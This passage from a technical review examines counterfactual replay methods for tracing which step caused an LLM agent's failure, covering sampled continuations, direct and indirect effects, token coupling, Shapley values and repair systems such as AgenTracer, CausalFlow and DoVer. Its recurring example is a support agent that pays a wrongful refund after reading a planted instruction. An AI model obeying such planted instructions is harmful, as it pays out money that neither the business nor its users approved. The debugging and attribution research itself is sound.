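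Experiments on real agents have mostly used far fewer continuations, and effects have been hard to detect. In one study, He and colleagues tested agents that search a codebase for the files related to a bug. They ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in 38 episodes, and 1,901 continuations in all. About 5% of the 190 effects were statistically significant, as expected by chance alone, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

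He and colleagues argue that more reruns are unlikely to solve this, because the uncertainty in their agents' results depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on the step. That may be right for this kind of search, but eight continuations could have detected only very large effects. For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference between two groups of eight runs is significant only if one group has at least five more successes than the other. He and colleagues used a finer score, the share of the correct files that the agent found, but half of the segments they measured showed no variation across eight runs.

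Zhang used more continuations and got a similar result. The small language model Qwen2.5-7B carried out simulated household tasks described in text. At each of 172 steps, Zhang ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated the experiment with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations. In the repeat, only three of the 172 effects had an interval that excluded zero. The typical interval was 0.59 wide on a scale where success is 1 and failure is 0.

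The effect sizes measured in the two halves of Zhang's experiment had a correlation of 0.74, but their rank order had a correlation of only 0.33. Both correlations were 0.24 when the first half used one run per action instead of 16, so the extra runs improved agreement on size much more than on order. One likely reason is that many steps have effects near zero, so their order is mostly noise. An investigator may therefore be able to tell that a few steps had large effects without being able to rank the rest.

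### More runs can move the point of commitment

Shah's rule selects the latest step with a detectable effect. Increasing the sample size K can make smaller effects detectable, so the point of commitment can move later even though the agent hasn't changed.

In the refund example, resampling the tool call at step 3 prevents the refund 1% of the time. The bootstrap interval excludes zero when at least about four continuations end without a refund. With 100 continuations, the chance of getting that many is 2%, so the rule almost always stops at the decision in step 2. With 1,000 continuations, the chance is 99%, so the rule almost always stops at the tool call instead.

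The same calculation for Mahale's chain gives the probability that the rule names each step:

| Continuations per step | Retrieval (step 1) | Inert step 2 | Tool call (step 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| 50 | 6% | 19% | 75% |
| 100 | less than 1% | 1% | 99% |

In almost one in five cases with 50 continuations, the rule selects a step that affects nothing. This happens when the investigator detects the small effect of redrawing the tool call while resampling step 2 but misses it by chance while resampling step 3.

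Setting a minimum effect size in advance prevents the drift, so that extra runs make the location more certain without moving it steadily later. With a minimum of 0.1, the rule would settle on the retrieval in this chain as K grew, and on the decision in the refund episode. Shen and colleagues use a fixed threshold for a related measure, the point of no return, which is the earliest step from which the upper confidence limit on the agent's chance of success stays at or below 15%. They require 24 continuations, which give an upper limit of about 10% if none succeeds.

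### Spending fewer continuations

Most steps in a long episode don't need a precise estimate. Shen and colleagues first run eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Where the success rate drops by at least 25 percentage points between two of these steps, they repeatedly test the midpoint and halve the interval until they reach a single step. They then increase the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. This takes about 276 continuations per failed episode, excluding the extra runs they used to test other models' judgments. Running 32 continuations from every step of a failed episode of median length (75 steps) would have taken about 2,400.

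The procedure is more efficient but still imprecise. In simulated repetitions based on the measured success rates, it found the exact step with the largest drop 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. A version that skipped the final increase in sample size used 147 continuations and found the exact step 16% of the time. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, no single drop accounted for half of the total loss, so often no step was clearly dominant.

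A limit on the number of steps can also distort the comparison. Shen and colleagues allowed each run 100 steps, so a continuation from step 80 had only 20 left. The success rate could then fall because the agent had made a mistake or because it was running out of steps. When they gave the continuations in ten episodes a full 100 steps, the largest drop in success rate stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of those episodes.

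Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, save runs by predicting most effects and testing a random selection. A model trained on earlier replays predicts each step's effect, d. The software then replays the step with a known probability p, running the original action once and an alternative once, and records the difference in outcome, D. The estimate is

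d + (S/p)(D − d),

where S is 1 if the software replayed the step and 0 if it didn't. Dividing by p makes each tested step stand in for similar steps that were not tested, so the prediction errors cancel out on average.

The correction can be very large for an individual step. If the predicted effect is 0.1, the probability of a replay is 0.2, and the replay shows a difference of 1, the estimate is 0.1 + (1 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 4.6, although no real effect can exceed 1. Meng and colleagues use these estimates to train search agents, where errors in both directions can average out over many decisions. In an artificial environment with known effects, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067 when they averaged the estimates over 256 repetitions. The method is much less useful for explaining a single failure, because the investigator has only one episode to average over.

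When even this requires too many replays, an investigator can predict which steps are worth examining without running any. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) recommends this only when few replays are feasible, and reports that replays are more accurate once there are enough of them. Its tests covered only deterministic replays and one kind of intervention, removing an event, so the method may work less well on ordinary agents.

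### Comparing only the next decision

Testing the effect on one decision takes far fewer resources than running the rest of the episode. The investigator keeps the history fixed up to step k, edits something the agent is about to read, and samples its next action several times with and without the edit. Each sample takes one model call, and the investigator doesn't have to execute the action or restore the environment.

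*Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in ContextEvo, a system that automatically revises how an agent's software stores and summarises its history. If the agent seems to have failed because a summary omitted an important fact, ContextEvo can restore the fact and check whether the next action changes. Li and colleagues chose this over full reruns partly because of cost and partly because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

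ContextEvo takes at most five samples of each kind, so testing one edit at each of 66 steps would require at most 660 model calls, compared with about 221,000 agent steps for 100 full continuations from each step. But five samples can reveal only drastic changes. Suppose the support agent decides to refund 60% of the time when it reads the planted instruction, and never without it. The investigator would typically see three refunds out of five with the instruction and none out of five without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each sample takes only one model call, so taking 50 of each kind would usually be practical and would be enough to rule out chance as a plausible explanation.

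A larger sample can't show what happens after the next decision. Deleting the planted instruction before step 1 probably wouldn't change the next action, because the agent would look up the order either way. The instruction has its effect one step later, when the agent decides whether to refund. An edit can also change the next action without changing the outcome, if the agent later corrects its course. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures only "local next-action sensitivity" and can't establish an effect on the task's result.

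When ContextEvo ran without the test, the agent's average score on 46 long command-line tasks fell from 44.8% to 41.1%. On the tasks that ContextEvo had learned from, however, the score rose from 47.0% to 48.6%. The agent attempted each task only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

The test is most informative when the next decision almost determines the outcome, as at step 2 of the refund episode. Investigators can also use it to choose which edits to follow to the end of the episode, as long as they don't discard an edit because of a null result when its effect might come later.

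## Separating direct, indirect and shared effects

A step can affect the outcome by itself, by changing what the agent does later, or only in combination with another step. If a coding agent deletes a test file, the project loses the file at once. The agent may also see no failing tests afterwards and stop too early. Another agent might do harm only if it both misreads a date and skips the check that would have caught the mistake. These cases need different fixes, but a step's total effect doesn't distinguish between them.

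### Direct and indirect effects

To find out what a step does by itself, an investigator changes it and holds every later action as it was in the original run. Mahale defines the direct effect of step k as

DE(k) = E[ Y | do(a_k = a′_k), a_{>k} = a_{>k}^fact ] − y_fact,

where a_{>k}^fact stands for the recorded later actions. Statisticians call this a natural direct effect. The indirect effect is the rest of the total effect, measured with common random numbers:

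IE(k) = TE_crn(k) − DE(k).

Suppose an investigator redraws the agent's decision at step 2 of the refund episode but keeps the recorded call to the refund tool fixed. The customer gets the money whatever the agent decides, so the decision has a direct effect of zero. If the agent can instead respond to its new decision, the chance of a refund falls from 100% to 60%, so the whole effect of −0.40 is indirect.

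In Mahale's four-step chain, the retrieval and the tool call each determine half of the outcome, and both were 1 in the original run. Redrawing the retrieval changes it to 0 half the time. When it changes and the tool call is held at 1, the outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the average direct effect is −0.25. If the tool call instead copies the new retrieval, the outcome falls to 0, so the average total effect is −0.50. The indirect effect is the remaining −0.25.

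Measuring a direct effect takes no further model calls, because the later actions come from the log. The tools still have to run again, since a recorded action can have a different result in a changed environment. If the agent deletes a file at step k and a recorded command fails later because the file is missing, that failure counts towards the direct effect.

### A held action the agent would rarely take

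Holding later actions fixed can create an episode that would never happen. In the refund example, the agent never calls the refund tool without first deciding to pay, but the direct effect depends on runs in which it decides not to pay and then pays.

The combination is possible in Mahale's chain, but rare. When the retrieval changes to 0, the agent would choose a tool call of 1 only one time in ten. The direct effect comes entirely from runs where the retrieval changes to 0, because nothing changes when the redrawn retrieval is 1.

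Mahale at first reported how plausible the held action was on average over all runs. In this chain, that average is uninformative because it is always 50%, however closely the tool call follows the retrieval. It is more useful to report separate figures for runs where the retrieval stayed the same and runs where it changed. In simulations, the agent would have taken the held action about 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. When the tool call copied the retrieval 99% of the time, the figures were 99% and 1%. The more consistently an agent acts on its earlier steps, the less realistic the direct effect becomes. Mahale recommends treating the indirect effect as a rough bound when the held action is this unlikely.

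### Sharing randomness after the texts diverge

The indirect effect raises another difficulty because later steps must reuse their original random draws even though the edit has changed the model's token probabilities.

In the earlier example, three tokens' probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Reusing the same uniform random number between 0 and 1 selects the same token only 80% of the time, because changing one token's probability shifts the intervals of all the tokens after it. The middle token's probability is still 0.3, but its interval moves from 0.5–0.8 to 0.4–0.7.

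Maximal coupling compares the probabilities directly. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, describe the procedure:

1. Take the token that the original run selected, with original probability p and new probability q.
2. Keep it in the edited run with probability min(1, q/p).
3. Otherwise, choose among the tokens whose probability rose, in proportion to how much each one rose.

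In the example, if the original run picks the first token, the edited run keeps it 80% of the time and otherwise switches to the third, and if the original run picks the second or third token, the edited run always keeps it. The runs therefore agree 90% of the time. In general, the probability that they agree is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. No other method can make the runs agree more often.

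Maximal coupling requires the original probabilities, so if nobody saved them, the investigator has to run the model on the original text again. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much agreement is lost by the simpler method of reusing the uniform draw. That loss varies even when the total variation distance and the number of tokens stay the same. In Mahale's tests with 32 tokens and a distance of 0.18, the simpler method gave 41% agreement for one set of distributions and 63% for another. The distributions were synthetic, and Mahale did not test either method on a language model. The formula for maximal coupling holds for any distribution, but the figures for the simpler method may not carry over.

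Gumbel sampling is a compromise that requires only shared random numbers. The software draws a separate random number u_i for each token i and selects the token with the smallest value of −ln(u_i)/p_i, where p_i is the token's probability. The edited run uses the same random numbers with its new probabilities. In the three-token example, the two runs select the same token 87% of the time. Daliri and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of a large and a small Gemma model, and Gumbel sampling often came close to the maximum agreement.

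Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, tested Gumbel sampling on edited text. They had two 8-billion-parameter models answer 2,000 prompts, replaced a random token in each answer, and regenerated the rest. Reusing the original random numbers kept the new text closer to the original than drawing new ones did, but the texts still diverged. When they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in one story, the next sentence stayed the same but the one after it differed. Maeve was eventually reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra ended the story alone and full of regret. Such differences have many more steps in which to grow during an agent's episode.

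Two investigators could measure different indirect effects in the same episode if they use different samplers. Chatzi and colleagues point out that two samplers can produce the same token probabilities but give different results for what the model would have written after an edit. To reconstruct what would have happened in that run, the investigators need the original software's sampler and random numbers.

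If the software used Gumbel sampling but nobody saved the random numbers, an investigator can draw new ones that would have produced the recorded text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) derives a procedure for this. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same text, so the result is a range of possible continuations.

Tool calls also need matching random draws across the runs being compared. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a tool-using agent in a simulated office where tool calls sometimes failed at random. The simulator tied each draw to the tool, the record being accessed, and how many times the agent had made that kind of call. A second lookup of the same order gets the same draw in both runs, even if it happens ten steps later in one. The draw doesn't depend on how the request is worded. The results of the call can still differ between runs,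 because they also depend on what the agent has already changed.

### When direct and indirect effects oppose each other

The share of a step's effect that passes through later steps is its indirect effect divided by its total effect. In Mahale's chain, the retrieval's share is 0.25/0.50, or one half. The ratio cannot be read as a share when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also makes a later verification step raise a flag. A modified chain represents this with the outcome

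y = 0.2·a_1 − 0.8·a_3,

where a_1 is the retrieval and a_3 the later step. Both were 1 in the original run, so the outcome was −0.6. The investigator redraws the retrieval, which becomes 0 half the time:

- With the later step held at 1, the average outcome is −0.7, so the direct effect is −0.10.
- With the later step free to follow the retrieval, the average outcome is −0.3, so the total effect is +0.30.
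- The indirect effect is 0.30 − (−0.10) = +0.40.

The "share" passing through the later step is then 0.40/0.30, or 4/3. A real share can't exceed 1, so this ratio should not be reported. A ranking based on it would place this retrieval above a step that acts only through later steps, which scores exactly 1. The ratio can also become arbitrarily large when the two effects nearly cancel. Capping it at 1 would hide the problem by making the retrieval appear to have no direct effect.

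The useful result is the pair of signed effects, −0.10 and +0.40, which show that the document helped in one way and hurt more in another. Mahale proposes computing a share only when the direct and total effects have the same sign and the direct effect is no larger than the total. A report should also state how many steps this rule excludes. Statisticians have known about the problem since the 1990s, but Mahale had still planned to rank steps by this share, and noticed the flaw before collecting any data.

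### Failures that need two errors

Some failures have no single decisive cause. Suppose an agent pays a wrongful refund only if it both misreads the order date and skips the manager's approval. It made both errors in the original run. If it takes either step again, it repeats that error with probability 0.3, independently of the other step.

| Errors held as they were | Chance of a wrongful refund |
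|---|---|
| neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| one | 0.30 |
| both | 1 |

The effect of one error depends on how the investigator treats the other. If the other error is held, redrawing this one lowers the chance of a refund from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. If the agent redraws the other step too, holding this error raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.3, an effect of 0.21. Together, the two errors have an effect of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Their separate effects don't add up to that total, since they sum to 1.4 when each is measured with the other error held and to 0.42 when each is measured with the other step redrawn.

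The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages over these possibilities. For each error it gives (0.7 + 0.21)/2 = 0.455, and the two values sum to 0.91. For an episode with T steps, the value of step i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S is any set of the other steps, and v(S) is the chance of failure when the agent's original actions are held at the steps in S and redrawn at all other steps. The fraction weights each set so that every order of adding the steps counts equally.

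Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on an artificial episode with this structure and a third step that had no effect. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about 0 for the third step, and they summed to 0.909 before rounding. The ordinary procedure, which holds fixed only the steps before the one it redraws, would give about 0.91 for the earlier error and 0.7 for the later one. Shah's point-of-commitment rule would then select only the later error.

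In the opposite case, either error alone could cause the failure. Redrawing one error while holding the other fixed changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. With the same 0.3 probabilities, each error has a Shapley value of 0.245, which correctly divides the total of 0.49 between them.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested both kinds of failure in simulated payment systems, where messages between systems could arrive late or get lost. In 27.8% of 320 episodes, the effects of repairing each message alone did not add up to the effect of repairing them all. Sharma also created 70 episodes in which either of two faulty messages was enough to cause the loss. Repairing each message alone never identified a cause in these episodes, but Shapley values always did.

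Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss took an average of 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley values. The search is the better choice for someone who needs to know what to fix but doesn't need to divide the responsibility. The agents in these tests were fixed programs, so one replay gave an exact answer. With a language model, it would take many continuations in place of each replay.

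### Sampling Shapley values

An exact calculation needs the chance of failure for every possible set of held steps. *MACIE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, notes that N contributors have 2^N possible sets. A 10-step episode therefore has 1,024 sets, and a 66-step episode has about 7 × 10^19.

Shah therefore estimates the values from a random sample of orders:

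1. Put the steps in a random order.
2. Run the agent K times with no steps held, and record how often it fails.
3. Hold the first step in that order at its original action and run the agent K more times. The change in the failure rate is that step's contribution.
4. Add the remaining steps one by one in the same way, until all are held.
5. Repeat with the reverse order, so that a step added early in one pass comes late in the other.
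6. Average each step's contributions over many pairs of orders.

Shah re-estimates the failure rate each time the same set of held steps comes up. Reusing the earlier estimate would save runs, but it would make the contributions look more consistent than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow. Shah also doesn't stop a pass early when the failure rate seems to have settled, because a decisive step might not have been added yet.

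With 20 runs per set, one order for a 66-step episode requires the agent to redraw 44,220 steps, as many as the whole single-step analysis with 20 continuations per step. A hundred orders would require about 4.4 million. An investigator can avoid most of this computation by dividing the episode into six blocks of consecutive steps. Six blocks form only 64 possible sets, so running each set 20 times would take 1,280 episodes and give a value for each block.

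Holding scattered steps fixed also assumes that step 40 of a new run corresponds to step 40 of the original. If the agent has taken a different route by then, the original action may make no sense, and the result describes an episode the agent would never produce.

### Credit for deciding and for acting

Shapley values can also give a misleading answer in a simple episode. In the refund example, the chance of a refund is 0.594 with nothing held, 0.99 with the decision held, and 1 with the refund call held. The decision's Shapley value is

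½[(0.99 − 0.594) + (1 − 1)] ≈ 0.20,

and the refund call's is

½[(1 − 0.594) + (1 − 0.99)] ≈ 0.21.

The call gets slightly more credit than the decision, although the agent calls the tool only because it has decided to pay. Half of the calculation keeps the call fixed and resamples the decision, so it includes runs in which the agent decides not to pay but pays anyway.

An investigator could avoid these runs by adding steps only in the order they happened. The decision then gets 0.396 and the call 0.01, which fits the example much better. But in the two-error case, the same rule gives the earlier error 0.21 and the later one 0.7, although they contributed equally. Sharma avoided such asymmetric Shapley values, citing Kelen and colleagues' finding that these values can produce counterintuitive results. Shapley values are therefore most useful for errors that an agent makes independently. Direct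 and indirect effects work better for describing how one step carries out a decision made in another.

### Effects through other agents and through the environment

When several agents work together, an action can affect the outcome through the other agents' responses or through changes in the environment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory for separating these routes. It builds on *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which defined the part of an effect that passes through a chosen group of agents.

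One example is a simulation of sepsis treatment in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. In one run where the treatment failed, it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation. About 37 percentage points of this effect came through later decisions by the AI and the clinician, and 45 through the patient's condition.

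Measuring each route separately and adding the results doesn't always give the total effect. Suppose a failure requires two wrong actions, and the later one copies the earlier one. Correcting either action alone prevents the failure, so each route appears to have the full effect of −1. Adding them gives −2, but the total effect is only −1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid counting the effect twice with the formula

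total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through the environment.

The reverse effect starts from the corrected run, keeps the agents' new actions, and measures what would change if the environment responded as though the original action had never been corrected. In the example, the later action is now right, so nothing changes and the reverse effect is zero. The formula therefore assigns the whole effect to the agents' later actions. Mahale's definition measures the direct effect first and counts the whole effect as direct, leaving zero for the indirect effect. Both divisions add up to the total effect, so the credit for an interaction depends on which convention the investigator chooses.

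Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among individual agents. In the sepsis example, the AI gets a larger share than the clinician. This could matter for assigning blame, since a clinician may be able to predict how a patient will respond to a drug but not how an unfamiliar AI will. If the clinician isn't responsible for the AI's reactions, they get 73.5% of the blame for their action. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the simulation, the sum of the separate effects through the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley values always added up to it.

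The theory relies on an assumption about how chance enters each decision and each change in the environment, and recorded outcomes alone can't confirm it. An investigator studying a software agent in a sandbox can instead rerun the episode if they have the original sampler and random draws. The number of effects to calculate grows exponentially with the number of agents. The experiments also included a grid-based delivery task in which a language model directed two other agents, and running the model took more than 90% of the computing time.

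*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses Shapley values to divide credit among agents, but calculates them from a single recorded run by mapping which agents' statements supported which parts of the final output. This avoids reruns, but the values depend on how accurately the map represents what influenced the result.

In the payment simulations, Sharma separated the effects of the agent's decisions from those of faults in the surrounding systems by rerunning each episode with the faults repaired. A comparison method that could change only the agent's actions attributed every loss caused by a faulty message, $114,383 in total, to the agent. One agent, which shipped goods at the first sign of payment, lost slightly less money on average with the faults than without them, because a missing message sometimes stopped it from shipping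 too early.

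## Finding and repairing the step where a task failed

Measuring a step's effect helps explain a failure, but a developer also needs to know what change would have prevented it. Several systems search for these changes automatically by correcting a step and checking whether the agent then completes the task. How much a developer can learn from a success depends on how the system chose the step, what the correction contained, and what would have happened without the correction.

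### Trying a correction at every step

The most thorough method tests the steps in order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used it to label failed episodes of multi-agent systems, in which several language models work on a task together. Their procedure closely follows the definition of a decisive step:

1. Give another model, DeepSeek-R1, the failed episode, any error messages and the correct answer to the task.
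2. Have it write a corrected action for the first step, without revealing the whole solution.
3. Put the corrected action into the episode and run all the later steps again.
4. If the task still fails, move on to the next step. If it succeeds, record this step as decisive and stop.

They also turned successful episodes into failures. DeepSeek-R1 corrupted one action, for instance by making a function return nothing, and the agents continued from there. If the task then failed, they used the corrupted step as the label. The two methods produced 2,476 labelled episodes from programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

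Each correction gets only one rerun, with no rerun of the original action for comparison. If the agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt even when the correction is useless, the method can label the wrong step. Suppose this happens in 10% of reruns. There is then a 52% chance that a useless correction appears to work and ends the search within the first seven steps. Because the search begins at the first step, these errors label a step that is too early.

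The corrupted episodes have a different weakness. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When Pro argues that AgenTracer regenerates the whole episode, so the steps before the corruption can change too. They give no figure for how often this happens.

*CausalFlow* also works through every step, but it doesn't stop at the first success. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step, and the system works out how the episode would end with each one. The step's causal responsibility score is

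CRS(i) = 1 if at least one correction of step i leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

Several steps in an episode can score 1, although in most repaired episodes only one or two did. If more than one correction of a step works, CausalFlow keeps the smallest. It measures size by the share of tokens that stay the same at the same position, with a penalty for a change in length. This measure is crude, because inserting one word at the beginning shifts every later token and can look like a complete rewrite.

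CausalFlow predicts the later steps when it can't execute them, and only one of its four benchmarks used real execution.

| Benchmark | Failed episodes | Repaired | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | prediction |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | execution |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | prediction |
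| MedBrowseComp (medical questions that need browsing) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | prediction |

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 43%, but 354 of these repairs were only predicted to succeed, not executed. One passage in the appendix lists GSM8K as executed, which contradicts the description of the experiments. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand from each of the two web benchmarks. Excluding unclear cases, they agreed with the model's grading on 20 of 22 repairs from one benchmark and 25 of 29 from the other. Such a check can catch a wrongly graded answer, but it can't show what a real search would have returned. The executed results also have a problem, because 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 runs on a set of only 974 Python problems.

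The comparison with simpler methods is mixed. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80% of failures on the Python problems, about twice CausalFlow's share, but made larger edits. On the medical questions, CausalFlow repaired 45% of failures and Self-Refine 4%, but Self-Refine could use only the search results it already had. On GSM8K, the structured log that CausalFlow needs lowered the agent's success rate from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

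### Testing a suspected step

Testing every step of a long episode takes a great many reruns, so other systems first read the log to pick out suspects. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, treat the result of this reading as a hypothesis and then test it. They mainly studied teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and gives instructions to the others, such as a web-browsing agent. DoVer has four stages:

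1. GPT-4o divides the log into attempts, with a new attempt wherever the orchestrator changes its plan.
2. For each attempt, it names one step as the likely mistake and gives a reason.
3. It rewrites the orchestrator's plan, or an instruction to another agent, at that step.
4. The software loads a checkpoint from that step, inserts the new text and lets the agents continue to the end. It does this three times.

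Dividing a failed log into attempts matters because the log often contains several approaches to the task, each with its own mistake. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When logs from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and other tools. In nine of them, more than one attempt contained a plausible decisive step.

DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. Otherwise, it checks whether the agents carried out the edit and how many more milestones they reached, out of up to five taken from a human solution. If they carried out the edit in at least two runs, the hypothesis is partly validated if they advanced by more than 20% and refuted if they advanced by less. All other results are inconclusive.

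| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

More than half of the tests (123 of 234) were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't follow the new instruction. For example, the browsing agent had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page and couldn't process PDFs. After Ma and colleagues fixed both problems, DoVer solved three tasks whose tests had been inconclusive.

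Even when a hypothesis is refuted, the step it names may still be where the task failed. In one refuted case, DoVer told the browsing agent to open a file it had already opened. The agents followed the instruction and the task failed again, so the diagnosis was wrong. But a different correction at the same step might have worked.

Reading the log first saves many reruns. The GAIA tasks from Who&When had an average of four attempts each, so DoVer tested about four steps per task, although some of the published logs run to 130 steps. The saving depends on the model that reads the log, which can miss the mistake altogether. On GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, 49% of reruns succeeded after an edit, but DoVer produced no edit for 73 of the 214 failures. Ma and colleagues explain that the model sometimes wrongly concludes that nobody made a mistake.

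An early error that looks harmless is especially easy to miss. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' AgenTracer work, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in early 2024. The browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but evidence of the mistake appeared only at step 11. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6, so testing only that step would have missed the cause.

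*AgentDebug*, described in ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, reads the log in two stages. A model first looks for possible errors at each step, whether in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It then selects the critical error, the one that led to the failure, and writes feedback for the agent's next try. The first stage makes the model less likely to skip an inconspicuous step, but it still chooses the critical error by reading the log.

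The AgentDebug researchers collected 200 failed episodes with expert labels: 100 from household tasks described in text, 50 from a simulated shopping site and 50 from GAIA. AgentDebug identified the responsible step with 17% higher accuracy than the strongest alternative. Its feedback raised task success rates by up to 26% in relative terms, which would raise a rate of 40% to about 50%. Some of the same researchers later built a toolkit that detects a failure, looks for its cause, attempts a recovery and reruns the agent. Zhu, Ye and colleagues explain in *AgentDebugX* that an error often surfaces at a later step than the one that caused it, so the toolkit investigates the whole episode over several turns before identifying a cause.

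### A failed web search and its repair

One of the tasks that DoVer repaired asks who designed a certain building in Chicago. To identify the building, the agents have to find an image that NASA published as its Astronomy Picture of the Day in the first week of August 2015. The Who&When log of this task contains four attempts:

- **Steps 0 to 38.** The browsing agent scrolls through the picture archive without finding the right dates. The human annotators chose step 32 as the decisive mistake, because the agent did not go straight to the bottom of the page as instructed.
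- **Steps 39 to 65.** The agents try a calendar. The orchestrator tells the browsing agent to click on a control that doesn't exist, and the browsing agent clicks on something unrelated.
- **Steps 66 to 87.** They go back to something like the first approach. Near the end, they propose using a pattern in the archive's web addresses.
- **Steps 88 to 92.** They start to follow this pattern, but a content filter blocks a call to the language model and the episode ends.

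The published log doesn't contain enough state to resume the task, so Ma and colleagues ran it again and saved checkpoints. The task failed again, and in the first attempt the browsing agent scrolled aimlessly past the entries it needed. DoVer's hypothesis was that the search strategy was wrong, so it replaced the scrolling instruction with one to search the archive directly, look only at 1–7 August 2015, and scan for "city lights" or "horizon".

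The orchestrator revised its plan, and the browsing agent ran the narrower search. The picture led them to the city of Marquette, named after Jacques Marquette. Chicago has a Marquette Building, designed by Holabird & Roche. The task asked for the first name in the firm's title, and the agents correctly answered "Holabird".

This repair changed the team's whole approach, so it doesn't confirm that the annotators were right about step 32. Other repairs might also have worked, such as getting the agents to notice the pattern in the web addresses during the first attempt. Ma and colleagues found more generally that several edits could each rescue the same task, which is one reason they score DoVer by its repairs and not by whether it names the "right" step.

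### The point at which failure becomes likely

A system can also look for the responsible part of an episode without proposing a repair. *Before the Fall* compares the agent's chance of failing from a given prefix with its chance of failing from the start. Let f(k) be the chance of failure when the agent continues from the first k steps of the recorded episode. The minimal failing prefix is the shortest one for which

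f(k) − f(0) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a margin that the investigator chooses. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time from the start, 25% of the time after four steps, and 90% after five. With a margin of 30 percentage points, the minimal failing prefix has five steps, so something at step 5 put the task in trouble.

If the agent nearly always fails from the start, no prefix can raise the failure rate much further, so searching its log for a decisive step is probably pointless. *Before the Fall* calls this a prefix-0 failure. Some episodes are unstable, meaning their reruns vary too much for the method to place them in either group.

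The researchers built 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds and orders, files and email, and inventory. The agents used Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models run locally. The first row of the table covers failures that occurred naturally. The second covers cases where the researchers altered some evidence, a memory or the arguments of a tool call, without directly damaging the environment.

| Failed episodes | Failure became likely partway through | Likely from the start | Unstable |
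|---|---|---|---|
| 25 natural failures | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 failures with an injected fault | 7 | 20 | 23 |

The second row gives reason to doubt labels based on injected faults. The researchers had put a fault into all 50 of those episodes, yet the method could trace only seven failures to a point partway through. AgenTracer would label the altered step as decisive whenever the altered episode failed. It does start from episodes that originally succeeded, which should exclude many hopeless tasks, but one success doesn't prove that the agent would usually succeed.

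The researchers also injected persistent faults as a positive control, to check that their replay software worked. They tried some simple repairs, but on too few episodes to rank them.

### Repairs, causes and second chances

One successful rerun of an edited episode isn't enough to tell whether the repair works, whether the repaired step caused the failure, or whether the agent would have recovered anyway.

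Suppose an agent completes a task in 50% of reruns after a correction at step 12. If it also succeeds in 45% of reruns that repeat its original action at that step, the correction made little difference. If it succeeds in only 5% of those, the correction works. Even then, step 12 may not be where the agent went wrong, because the correction may have supplied information that would have helped just as much at step 5.

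Neither CausalFlow nor DoVer includes a rerun with the original action. This matters more for CausalFlow, which attributes the failure to a step if at least one of three corrections succeeds. If an agent recovers in 20% of reruns whatever the edit, three useless corrections would meet that standard 49% of the time. DoVer requires two successes out of three, which useless corrections would achieve only 10% of the time.

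Some of CausalFlow's repairs seem to work once and then fail when retested. By definition, every step with a score of 1 has a correction that works, but CausalFlow reports a working correction for only 68% to 84% of these steps, depending on the benchmark.

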